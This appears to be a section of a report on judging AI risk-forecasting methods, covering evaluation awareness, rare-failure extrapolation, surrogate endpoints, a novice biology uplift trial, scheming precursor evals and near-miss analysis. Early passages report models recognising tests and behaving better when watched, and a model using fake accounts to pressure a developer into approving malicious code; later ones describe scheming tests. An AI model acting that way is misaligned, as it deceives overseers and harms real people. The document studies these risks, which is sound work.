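Evaluation awareness means a model recognises when somebody is testing it. If it then behaves better than it would in deployment, every method that relies on tests will understate the risk. Williams and colleagues measured how common this is in GPT-5.2, using other copies of the model to classify its conversations and monitor its reasoning.

| | Real use | Simulation | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
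|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | about 100% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% | 0% |
| Reasoning about oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The alignment tests check whether a model will deceive, cheat or sabotage. When asked, GPT-5.2 could tell nearly every test from ordinary use, largely from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It noticed unprompted much less often, at a rate of 27% (second row of the table). That figure comes mostly from one set of tests about sabotaging safety research, where the rate was 44%. In several other tests the rate was zero.

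Deployment simulation largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests because its prompts come from real users. Tests made of adversarial or invented prompts remain vulnerable to it, and converting their scores into rates helps only if successive models recognise the tests equally often. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the test scenarios it mistakes for real use and in 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 30% of them, it misbehaves in 7.6% of the test overall. If its successor recognises 90% and is otherwise identical, the figure falls to 2.8%. A line fitted to earlier models would then forecast much less misbehaviour in deployment, although the actual rate would be unchanged.

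Newer models do seem to be more aware that they are being tested. According to Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice in 43% of audit conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without those numbers, nobody can correct a forecast for the effect of evaluation awareness. OpenAI also describes evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra.

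An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether models have really improved or have just noticed that they are being tested. During a cybersecurity test at AISI, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Both AISI and Anthropic found it the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they had noticed the test.

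When a model recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour deserves much less weight as evidence than its bad behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real.

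### Does the ranking carry over to severe harm?

Some faults would make a method less accurate for both common and severe misbehaviour. For example, a test that models recognise, or a simulator with broken tools, will probably give misleading results about both. If a method can't predict how often a model will invent facts, when there are hundreds of cases to check against, its results give no reason to trust it on cyberattacks.

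Success on common misbehaviour is harder to generalise to severe harm. Deployment simulation does well on common misbehaviour because it draws on ordinary conversations, where common faults turn up. That sample may include nobody who behaves like a criminal planning a $100 million attack. Adversarial prompts are a poor guide to everyday rates because testers choose unusual cases, but the worst harms are likely to occur in unusual cases. Adversarial prompts could therefore be the better guide to severe harm.

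A developer can look for signs of a reversal by checking whether the ranking holds as the behaviour gets rarer. Of the nine categories that both methods covered in the GPT-5.4 data, the simulation beat Challenging Prompts on three of the four rarest and three of the other five. These results show no sign of a reversal, but nine categories are very few, and the most common was only about 30 times as common as the rarest. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is hundreds of times rarer than even the rarest category.

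Sheahan and Carroll found a more direct hint. They used a model to judge how 15 models from four companies replied to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and ranked the 15 by how often the judge flagged a problem. Eleven of them also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long scenarios to draw out high-stakes misbehaviour such as deception and resisting oversight. The Petri scores put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order as the WildChat ranking.

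One explanation is that everyday and high-stakes misbehaviour have common causes, so a model's record on one predicts its record on the other. More cautiously, Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall scores may depend heavily on ordinary faults, such as poor judgment about what to refuse, in which case both rankings measure general quality. They don't know which explanation is right. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's models, though an older OpenAI judge produced almost the same order. Even if the first explanation is right, it concerns how models rank, and would not show that the best method for predicting everyday faults is also the best for predicting disasters.

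The study also leaves out two of the four methods the developer is choosing between, because no specialist panel or forecasting crowd predicted GPT-5.4's rates. A developer could easily include them by sending both groups the list of categories, the previous model's rates and the test results before each release. Within weeks, it would have scores for all four methods on the same questions.

### Behaviour rarer than the sample

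A simulation can only find failures that occur in the conversations it re-runs. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a simulation of one million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

So more than nine times out of ten, the failure would not appear in the simulation, even though Model M would produce it about 50 times a month in deployment. By the rule of three, the simulation would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of producing the failure even once. Someone would also have to notice it. When the team looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations, it assumed that its audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. For a 95% chance of this failure appearing ten times, the simulation would need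 nearly 160 million conversations.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast such failures from a small sample. Their method relies on the fact that a model can reply differently each time it gets the same query. A query that the model refuses in one test might still draw dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts. They call the chance of a dangerous reply the query's elicitation probability, p. It is more informative than a single reply because it shows how close a query that looked safe came to failing.

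The method extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in the sample. It first converts each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher p gives a higher score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, says that the largest values in many kinds of sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one called the Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, the share of queries S that score above ψ satisfies ln S = aψ + b, where a is negative. The score that only one query in n exceeds is found by setting S = 1/n:

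ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample, then substitutes a larger value of n. In terms of the original probabilities, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability p above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. At these thresholds, −ln p is 9.21 and 6.91, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by 0.75. The forecast for the most dangerous query in 10,000 is then e^(−5.18), or 0.6%, and for the most dangerous in 100,000 it is e^(−3.89), or 2%, far higher than for any query in the original sample.

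A second quantity is the chance that at least one reply goes wrong when the model answers each of n queries once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This chance can be high even if each reply is very unlikely to go wrong. With 100,000 queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance of a bad reply, it is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, fitted the formula to between 100 and 1,000 of them, and forecast the highest elicitation probability in up to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method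 that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Some of the true probabilities were so small that an error of this size made no practical difference. Underestimates are a particular concern because they give false reassurance, and the formula underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

The method assumes that the sample comes from the same distribution as the queries in use, but attackers change their approach when one fails, and new abilities attract new users. It also assumes that the ten highest scores already lie in the part of the tail where the formula holds. With only ten points, the forecast can change a lot from one sample to the next. The "deployments" in the experiments were larger sets of machine-written queries, at most about a thousand times the size of the sample, whereas a year of Model M's use is 6,000 times as large as a sample of a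 million conversations. Before relying on such a forecast, a developer could fit the formula to 1,000 of its conversations and check the result against the full million.

Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 100,000 by ordinary sampling takes hundreds of thousands of attempts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful replies far more often, sample from that version, and weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, if 100 of 1,000 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 10,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate for the original is 100/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100,000. Each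 estimate covers a single query, so the developer still has to know which queries people will send.

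## Testing methods on intermediate steps toward harm

Intermediate steps lead towards a disaster, unlike most everyday misbehaviour. For example, before a criminal can do $100 million of damage with Model M, the model has to write working attack code and the criminal has to get into a company's network. These steps happen sooner and more often than the disaster, so a developer can check forecasts of them within months. The developer still has to consider whether the method that best predicts the step also best predicts the harm.

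Medical researchers have the same problem. A trial that waits for heart attacks takes years, so they often measure something quicker, such as cholesterol, called a surrogate endpoint. Hormone replacement therapy after menopause lowers cholesterol, but a randomized trial found that it increased heart disease. Doctors had long assumed it would protect women's hearts, because people with low cholesterol have less heart disease. According to *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003), the therapy presumably increased heart disease by another route, such as making the blood clot more easily. Statins also lower cholesterol, and they do prevent heart attacks. Whether cholesterol is a reliable surrogate therefore depends on the class of drug being tested.

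### When a step can stand in for the harm

The statistician Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A surrogate must be related to the true outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. If it does, patients with the same surrogate result will fare equally well on average, whether or not they had the treatment. Cholesterol fails this test for hormone therapy, since women on the therapy had more heart disease than expected from their cholesterol levels.

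A risk assessment method doesn't treat anybody, but the test can be adapted by putting the method's forecast in the place of the treatment. Once the developer knows whether the step happened, the forecast should hold no further information about whether harm will follow. Suppose harm follows with probability a if the step happens and b if it doesn't. A method that gives the step a probability of p then implies a forecast for the harm of b + (a − b)p. If the adapted condition holds, the expected Brier scores are related by

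score on the harm = K + (a − b)² × score on the step

where K is the same for every method. The method that scores better on the step will then score better on the harm, as long as a and b differ. The formula also explains why the step is worth using. If a is 5% and b is zero, a lead of 0.1 on the step becomes a lead of 0.00025 on the harm, which is far too small to detect in a few hundred releases.

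Without that condition, a stand-in can rank two methods wrongly even if the harm never happens without it. Take an invented case of 1,000 releases in which outside researchers get 100 of the models to write working attack code. Five of the 100 lead to a large attack, and none of the other 900 do, so the code and the attacks are clearly correlated. Before release, a benchmark and a red team had each warned about some of the models:

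| | Benchmark | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Releases with a warning | 80 | 30 |
| Warned about, of the 100 that wrote attack code | 75 | 20 |
| Peirce score for attack code | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Warned about, of the 5 that led to a large attack | 1 | 5 |
| Peirce score for large attacks | 0.12 | 0.97 |

The benchmark predicts the step much better than the red team does, but it is much worse at predicting the harm. Of the 100 models that wrote attack code, 90 can exploit only old flaws that most companies have already patched, and the benchmark tests only old flaws. The red team looked for unpatched flaws and warned about all ten models that could exploit them. Half of those ten led to a large attack. Across all 100 models, a large attack followed in five of the 20 cases with a red-team warning and in none of the 80 without one. The condition therefore fails, because the warning still helped predict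 harm once the step was known.

Here the developer can solve the problem by using a narrower step and counting only working code against unpatched flaws. The red team caught all ten of these cases, and the benchmark caught two. Half the cases led to a large attack both among those the benchmark caught (one of two) and among those it missed (four of eight), so its warnings don't help predict which of these cases will lead to one.

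Something similar happened in a trial of finasteride, a prostate drug. Men who took it were less likely to develop prostate cancer, but a larger share of the cancers they did develop were high-grade, the kind more likely to kill. Counting all cancers alike would have hidden this difference.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's standard very high and probably unrealistic. The main alternative in medicine is to look at many earlier trials and see how well effects on the surrogate predicted effects on the true outcome, but there are rarely enough trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, which concerns cancer, notes that surrogates are usually valid for predicting how individual patients will do, but less often for comparing treatments. For catastrophic AI harms there are no earlier comparisons, so the developer can only argue that Prentice's condition roughly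 holds, by considering what information about the harm each method might capture that the intermediate step does not. This argument is easier to make for two benchmarks of the same kind than for a benchmark and a red team.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of an intermediate step, a randomized trial of whether language models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five basic tasks using low-risk materials. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without a teacher. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous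 requests switched off. The staff who graded the results didn't know which group anyone was in.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three tasks that the researchers considered essential. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62 (P = 0.759). On this measure alone, the models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters.

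The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, for which about 75 people per group would have been more than enough. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial with 80% power to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need more than 250 people per group.

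The researchers afterwards fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate by 1.42 on a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 for completing the three essential tasks (0.69 to 2.35). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4, which appears to be the second interval. Both intervals include 1, meaning no effect, and both make a fourfold gain look unlikely. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than a registered one.

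There were also signs that the models helped with intermediate steps. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and statistically significant.

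Progress on the smaller steps may still be a good stand-in for finishing. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated trials of cancer screening and found average power of 76% for the surrogate, advanced cancer, but only 37% for deaths. A trial will therefore often find an effect on even a valid surrogate and none on the final outcome. The laboratory trial fits that pattern, but it fits a small or zero effect on finishing equally well.

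Completing the tasks is only a proxy for carrying out a biological attack. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. The trial also provides little evidence about people with scientific training, who may be more dangerous even without the models and may use them better.

### Who predicted the result

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to forecast them. The table gives median forecasts of the share of people who would complete all three essential tasks, along with the planning assumptions.

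| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Planning assumptions | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The superforecasters' estimate was close for the internet-only group but too high for the group with models. If the true success rate with models had been 16%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about 0.4%, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the superforecasters' error and even less likely to explain the virologists'.

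The evidence that superforecasters are better than virologists at this kind of question is weak. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, and the superforecasters with all the experts, on both forecasts. None of the four differences was statistically significant. The smallest p-value was 0.065, for the virologists' forecast of the group with models. When they resampled the forecasters at random, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples, but the order may have changed in almost a quarter of them.

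More forecasters would have helped only up to a point, because all of them were forecasting the same trial. Success rates turned out low, so whichever group tended to give low numbers was going to win. Had the tasks been easier, the virologists might have come first. (The forecasters' wider records are a matter for the section on judging experts and forecasters.)

The ranking also depends on which quantity is being forecast. Somebody worried about AI mainly needs to know how much the models help, and the virologists did no worse at predicting that. Their medians imply that models multiply the success rate by 1.33, almost exactly the pooled estimate of 1.32, while the superforecasters' medians imply a factor of two. Dividing one median by another is crude, and both factors are well within the trial's interval, so the trial doesn't show which group understood the effect of AI better. It mainly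 shows that the virologists greatly overestimated what beginners can do in eight weeks.

Trusting the most accurate forecasters would not change the estimate of the harm much. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 people, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, who had done best on 12 questions about the trial. Their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters. After seeing the results, they lowered it to 0.10%. These differences are small compared with the spread among all forecasters, the middle half of whom initially ranged from 0.005% to 1%. That range narrowed in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had also seen each other's answers, so they may have partly been copying each other.

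The forecasters regarded the trial as a partial proxy for outbreak risk. They put that risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without. So a fivefold increase in the laboratory success rate would roughly double their estimate of the risk.

The survey covered specialists and forecasting crowds, but not the developer's other two methods, red-teaming and benchmarks. To include those in a repeat, someone would first have to convert their results into predicted success rates.

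### Why tests on a computer gave a different answer

Benchmarks at the time suggested that models would help a great deal. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties. Results of this kind also led specialists in the 2025 biorisk study to raise their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%.

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), measured how much models help novices with biology problems done on a computer. Novices worked on eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

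Both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain the gap between a fourfold gain and one of about a third. But the participants and measures differed. In the study that found the fourfold gain, ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with and without models, and 47 people with programming experience did the longer coding problems, usually one each. Ten people is a small sample for drawing conclusions about novices in general. Still, the lower end of this study's interval is 2.63 and the upper end of the trial's pooled interval is 2.62, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the gap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses both studies, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

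The UK's AISI also found that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory procedure, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Writing a procedure is an earlier step toward harm than carrying it out. AISI's internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, which suggests they are more capable than Hong and colleagues' result indicates, but the success rate is hard to interpret without the rate for people who had no model.

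The gap may exist because laboratory work depends on skills that people learn by watching and doing. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Novices may also be unable to get good answers from a model or tell when it is wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than novices who used similar models.

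The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task. Before starting practical work, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people with models had requested the right materials but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested and used wrong materials. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41% instead of 21%. The higher figure may overstate beginners' practical skill, since people who planned well may also have been more careful in the lab.

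Some of the failures in the trial involved problems that a computer-based test can cover, and models with high benchmark scores still gave wrong answers when beginners asked vague questions. Better tests could therefore close part of the gap between benchmark results and trial results. They would need to use novices' own questions and record, before any laboratory work, whether each novice ended up with a workable plan.

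### Newer models and trained scientists

The trial is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and they expect that future trials could find a larger effect. The forecasters, however, expected little change. After seeing the 2025 result, they predicted that 7% of people with models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Active Site says it is committed to running more trials, but there appears to be no published full-scale repeat yet.

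Existing tests are smaller and done only on a computer. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for laboratory work that could contribute to a biological weapon. Some used an early version of Beam, and others used Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans against a list of 14 requirements. Reflection states that the result is not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Because the trial compared two models, it also can't show how much either one helps compared with the internet. Reflection's own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

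Time is a bigger obstacle to such trials than money. METR (2026), a research group that employs a co-author of the trial, puts its cost at $1.9 million, between the estimated $0.4 million for a leading virology benchmark and the $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. But the trial took four people more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while the participants were working. METR proposes running such trials about every six months and using the results to check the benchmarks that companies run on every model between trials. It accepts that this is safe only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which rules out models whose weights anyone can download.

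There also appears to be no published laboratory trial of this kind with trained scientists. METR explains that experts are harder to recruit, that success is harder to define when the research is new, and that the work needs closer oversight. The nearest evidence is a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT on how researchers use AI. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that they use it a lot, but that it helps them less in the laboratory. The report covers ordinary research, so it doesn't measure what a small group of experts could do with a model if they wanted to cause harm.

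### Early-warning tests for scheming

Some companies' safety policies rely on another kind of intermediate step, the abilities a model would need before it could do something dangerous. The companies test for these abilities with precursor evaluations and plan to act when a model passes them. Evaluators rarely check afterward whether their own precursor evaluations worked, but Apollo Research did so in *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025).

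The tests concern scheming, in which a model deceives or undermines its developers or users to pursue a goal that conflicts with theirs. In May 2024 Apollo Research wrote tests of two abilities that it thought scheming requires, reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what other people know. In December 2024 it published tests of scheming itself, which give a model a goal and then let it discover that its developers or users want something else. To check whether the earlier tests predicted scores on the later ones, it ran 22 models 100 times on each evaluation.

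Scores on the precursors predicted scheming weakly. Apollo Research wanted to establish, for example, that no model scoring below 0.3 on the precursors scores above 0.1 on scheming. It tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each level of difficulty. Many of the resulting rules missed models that scored high on scheming, and the rules with few misses were often almost trivially true. Apollo judged the error rates "unacceptably bad" for high-risk uses.

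The easy versions of the precursor tests were somewhat useful, while the hard versions were neutral or misleading. In one task, the model has to write an email containing a word that a filter garbles. The easy version mentions the filter, but the hard version gives no hint of it, and even very capable models often scored zero because they failed to check their output. A test that depends on one unusual insight can fail to give a warning until models are already dangerous. On the hard versions, precursor scores were often no higher than scheming scores, so they would not have given early warning of scheming. Someone choosing a test in advance could not have known that the easy versions would work better.

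Prentice's condition suggests another reason for the weak results. Precursor scores correlated strongly with general ability (0.82), but scheming scores correlated with it much more weakly (0.41, not statistically significant). Apollo Research thinks its scheming tests measure a model's inclination to scheme as well as its ability. A precursor that measures only ability can't capture the effect of training changes that make a model more inclined to scheme.

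This check used results on scheming tests as the outcome. Apollo Research wrote both the precursor tests and the scheming tests, and both put the model in a similar simulated setting with tools, which should have made the scheming results easier to predict than real behaviour in deployment. But flaws in the scheming tests would weaken the measured relationship even if the precursors were good. Apollo Research calls the work a research note, less rigorous than its published papers, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from one small set of tests.

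The paper recommends testing for the dangerous ability directly wherever possible, and encourages other evaluators to check their own early warnings in the same way. A developer with old scores could start without running new tests, by listing the models that later crossed a danger threshold and counting how many had set off the early warning first.

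## Learning from near misses and single incidents

A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not. Near misses come from actual use rather than from laboratory trials or scheming tests, and they are much more common than disasters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a healthcare estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as events that cause harm. If a developer knew how close each near miss had come to a disaster, it could estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened. American nuclear regulators have tried to do this for reactors since 1979.

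### The reactor precursor programme

US law requires nuclear plants to report every failure of a safety function to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Staff on the commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme screen these reports and estimate a conditional probability of core damage for each serious event. This is the chance that the reactor's core would have been badly damaged, given what had already gone wrong.

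The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two versions of the calculation. If an event such as a loss of outside electricity required the reactor to respond, analysts estimate the chance that the remaining safety systems would have failed too. If safety equipment was broken but was not needed, they estimate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A backup pump broken for six months therefore counts about six times as much as one broken for a month. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

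In January 2012, for example, electrical faults cut off outside power to the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas. The NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* puts the probability of an accident, given that event, at 5 in 10,000. Adding up such probabilities gives an expected number of accidents, which was about 0.001 for the eight precursors from that fiscal year. Two of the precursors account for four-fifths of that total.

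Suppose an industry has 40 near misses in a year, and each had, on average, a 1 in 200 chance of becoming an accident. The expected number of accidents is 40 × 1/200, or 0.2 a year, which is one every five years. If the near misses are independent, the chance of a year without an accident is (1 − 1/200)^40, or 82%, so such a year is very weak evidence of safety. The 40 near misses are much better evidence, provided that 1 in 200 is right. If the true figure is 1 in 2,000, the industry should expect an accident every fifty years.

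### The dispute over the first estimate

*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), the programme's first report, screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 closely and identified 169 precursors. It used these to estimate a rate of 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. Earlier risk studies, which calculated their estimates from the failure rates of individual parts, averaged about 0.3 per 1,000, according to an internal NRC memo, *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983). The precursor estimate was about 6 to 15 times as high.

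The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, re-examined the main events and concluded that the estimate was thirty times too high. It objected, among other things, that the models did not match the plants' actual equipment, understated operators' ability to improvise, and included some failures that didn't matter.

Other differences in the institute's analysis changed what it was estimating. It allowed for repairs plants had made since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, which is sensible for predicting future accidents but doesn't show that the risk was lower before the repairs. It also extended the period into 1982 without adding any precursors from the extra years. If there are ten events in 400 reactor-years, the rate is 2.5 per 100 reactor-years. Counting 600 reactor-years without looking for new events lowers it to 1.7.

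After the reviews, the contractors lowered their estimate only slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000. Minogue judged this "not inconsistent" with the risk studies, given the uncertainties, after excluding the three worst events: Three Mile Island, a fire at Browns Ferry and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco. Minogue assumed that repairs had made repeats much less likely. But excluding these events makes the comparison too generous as a test of the earlier risk studies. By Minogue's account, such studies modelled the operators' mistakes at Three Mile Island poorly, and Rancho Seco arguably belonged to a class of accident that they had omitted.

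Three Mile Island, the only event that ended in severe core damage, supplied about half of the original estimate. One accident is weak evidence about a rate, because it is compatible with an expected number from 0.025 to 5.6 (the exact 95% interval), a range of more than 200 to 1. In the preface to Minarick and Kukielka's report, the director of the centre where they worked asked whether anyone could tell if such accidents had been due every 4 years or every 100. He or she thought the estimate might be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high. The risk studies' average lay within that range, so the data could not resolve the disagreement.

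Another review, *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983), came from a separate team at the company that had done much of the original work. The team accepted the ranking of events but advised against treating the total as an absolute estimate. Many errors that would make the total badly wrong leave the ranking unchanged. If every conditional probability is ten times too high, for example, so is the total, but the most dangerous event is still at the top of the list.

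The programme's next report covered 1980 and 1981 and used the same screening criteria. Its estimate was 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years, compared with 2.3 for the earlier period (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). Plants had made many repairs by then, but there also happened to be no accident in those two years. The programme later changed its criteria and models so often that Sattison advises against using its reports to infer any overall trend in risk.

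### Why near misses only partly test a risk model

Precursor analysis is partly circular. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2021) explains that analysts observe the first part of an accident and then use a risk model to calculate how close it came to core damage. If the model is wrong about the remaining part, the result will be wrong too.

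The invented cybercrime scenario from earlier shows how this can produce false agreement. It predicted 240 break-ins a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming an attack costing more than $100 million. That chance is the product of a 20% chance of spreading through the network, a 25% chance of then locking the victim's systems and a 0.2% chance of then costing that much.

If investigators then count 240 real break-ins, the near-miss estimate is 0.024 large attacks a year, which matches the scenario's prediction. But only the number of break-ins was observed. If 2% of successful attacks actually cost more than $100 million, both estimates are ten times too low even though they agree.

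The observed part is a real test, however. If investigators find 480 break-ins and 96 of them spread, the scenario's estimate of how often break-ins spread was right, but its estimate of the number of break-ins was off by a factor of two. Near misses can also expose a route to disaster that the model leaves out, as Rancho Seco arguably did. Minogue explains that estimates become less reliable the further they go beyond what analysts have observed, which makes the core damage figure, the programme's best-known result, its least reliable. Some inputs were assumptions. Basin and colleagues note that when a routine test found a system broken, the analysts assumed a 90% chance of restoring it in time if staff could easily fix it from the control room, and 50% if they had to go to the equipment. The NRC accordingly lists only "partial validation" of risk assessment among the programme's aims.

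For the same reason, a developer should compare its methods on the part of the route to disaster that it can observe. Suppose investigators find 40 cases in a year in which criminals used Model M to break into a large company. The forecasting crowd's 0.3% implies that each case had about a 1 in 13,000 chance of becoming a $100 million attack, while the specialists' 4% implies about 1 in 1,000. Nobody can look up the right figure, and asking the specialists for it would decide the comparison in their favour. But the developer could have asked both groups before release how many such cases they expected investigators to find in a year. If the crowd said two and the specialists said 50, the crowd was badly wrong about the number of break-ins, whether or not it was right about the chance of each one becoming a $100 million attack.

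### Airlines with more incidents were not more dangerous

Counting near misses is much easier than estimating how close each one came to an accident, but a plain count can mislead. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Barnett and Wang, Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) compared major US airlines between January 1990 and March 1996. It measured each airline's death risk as the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed. The correlation between this risk and the airlines' rates of reported incidents was −0.10, so airlines with higher rates were, if anything, slightly safer.

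Surprisingly, more serious events were a worse guide to the risk of death. The correlation with that risk was −0.29 for non-fatal accidents and −0.34 for serious non-fatal accidents alone. Changes over time were just as misleading. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled at the major domestic airlines, while the risk of death fell to a third of its earlier level.

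The *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, a study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reviewed earlier research and came to a similar conclusion. One study it covers found no relationship between airlines' incident rates and their accident rates. Another found no statistically significant link between near collisions in the air and actual collisions. The one exception was among smaller airlines, where those that had faced more enforcement action also had more accidents, but it was unclear which had led to which.

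Incidents may still be useful as a warning despite these results. The largest US airlines had only 15 fatal accidents in 44.7 million flights from 1987 to 1996, so each airline's record was mostly luck, and even a good predictor could have looked poor. USAir had 19% of those flights and 53% of the fatal accidents when each is weighted by the share of passengers killed. Barnett and Wang calculated that even if all the airlines had been equally safe, there was an 11% chance that the unluckiest would do this badly. USAir's death risk was about five times that of its rivals in that decade, but had been about a fifth of theirs in the decade before.

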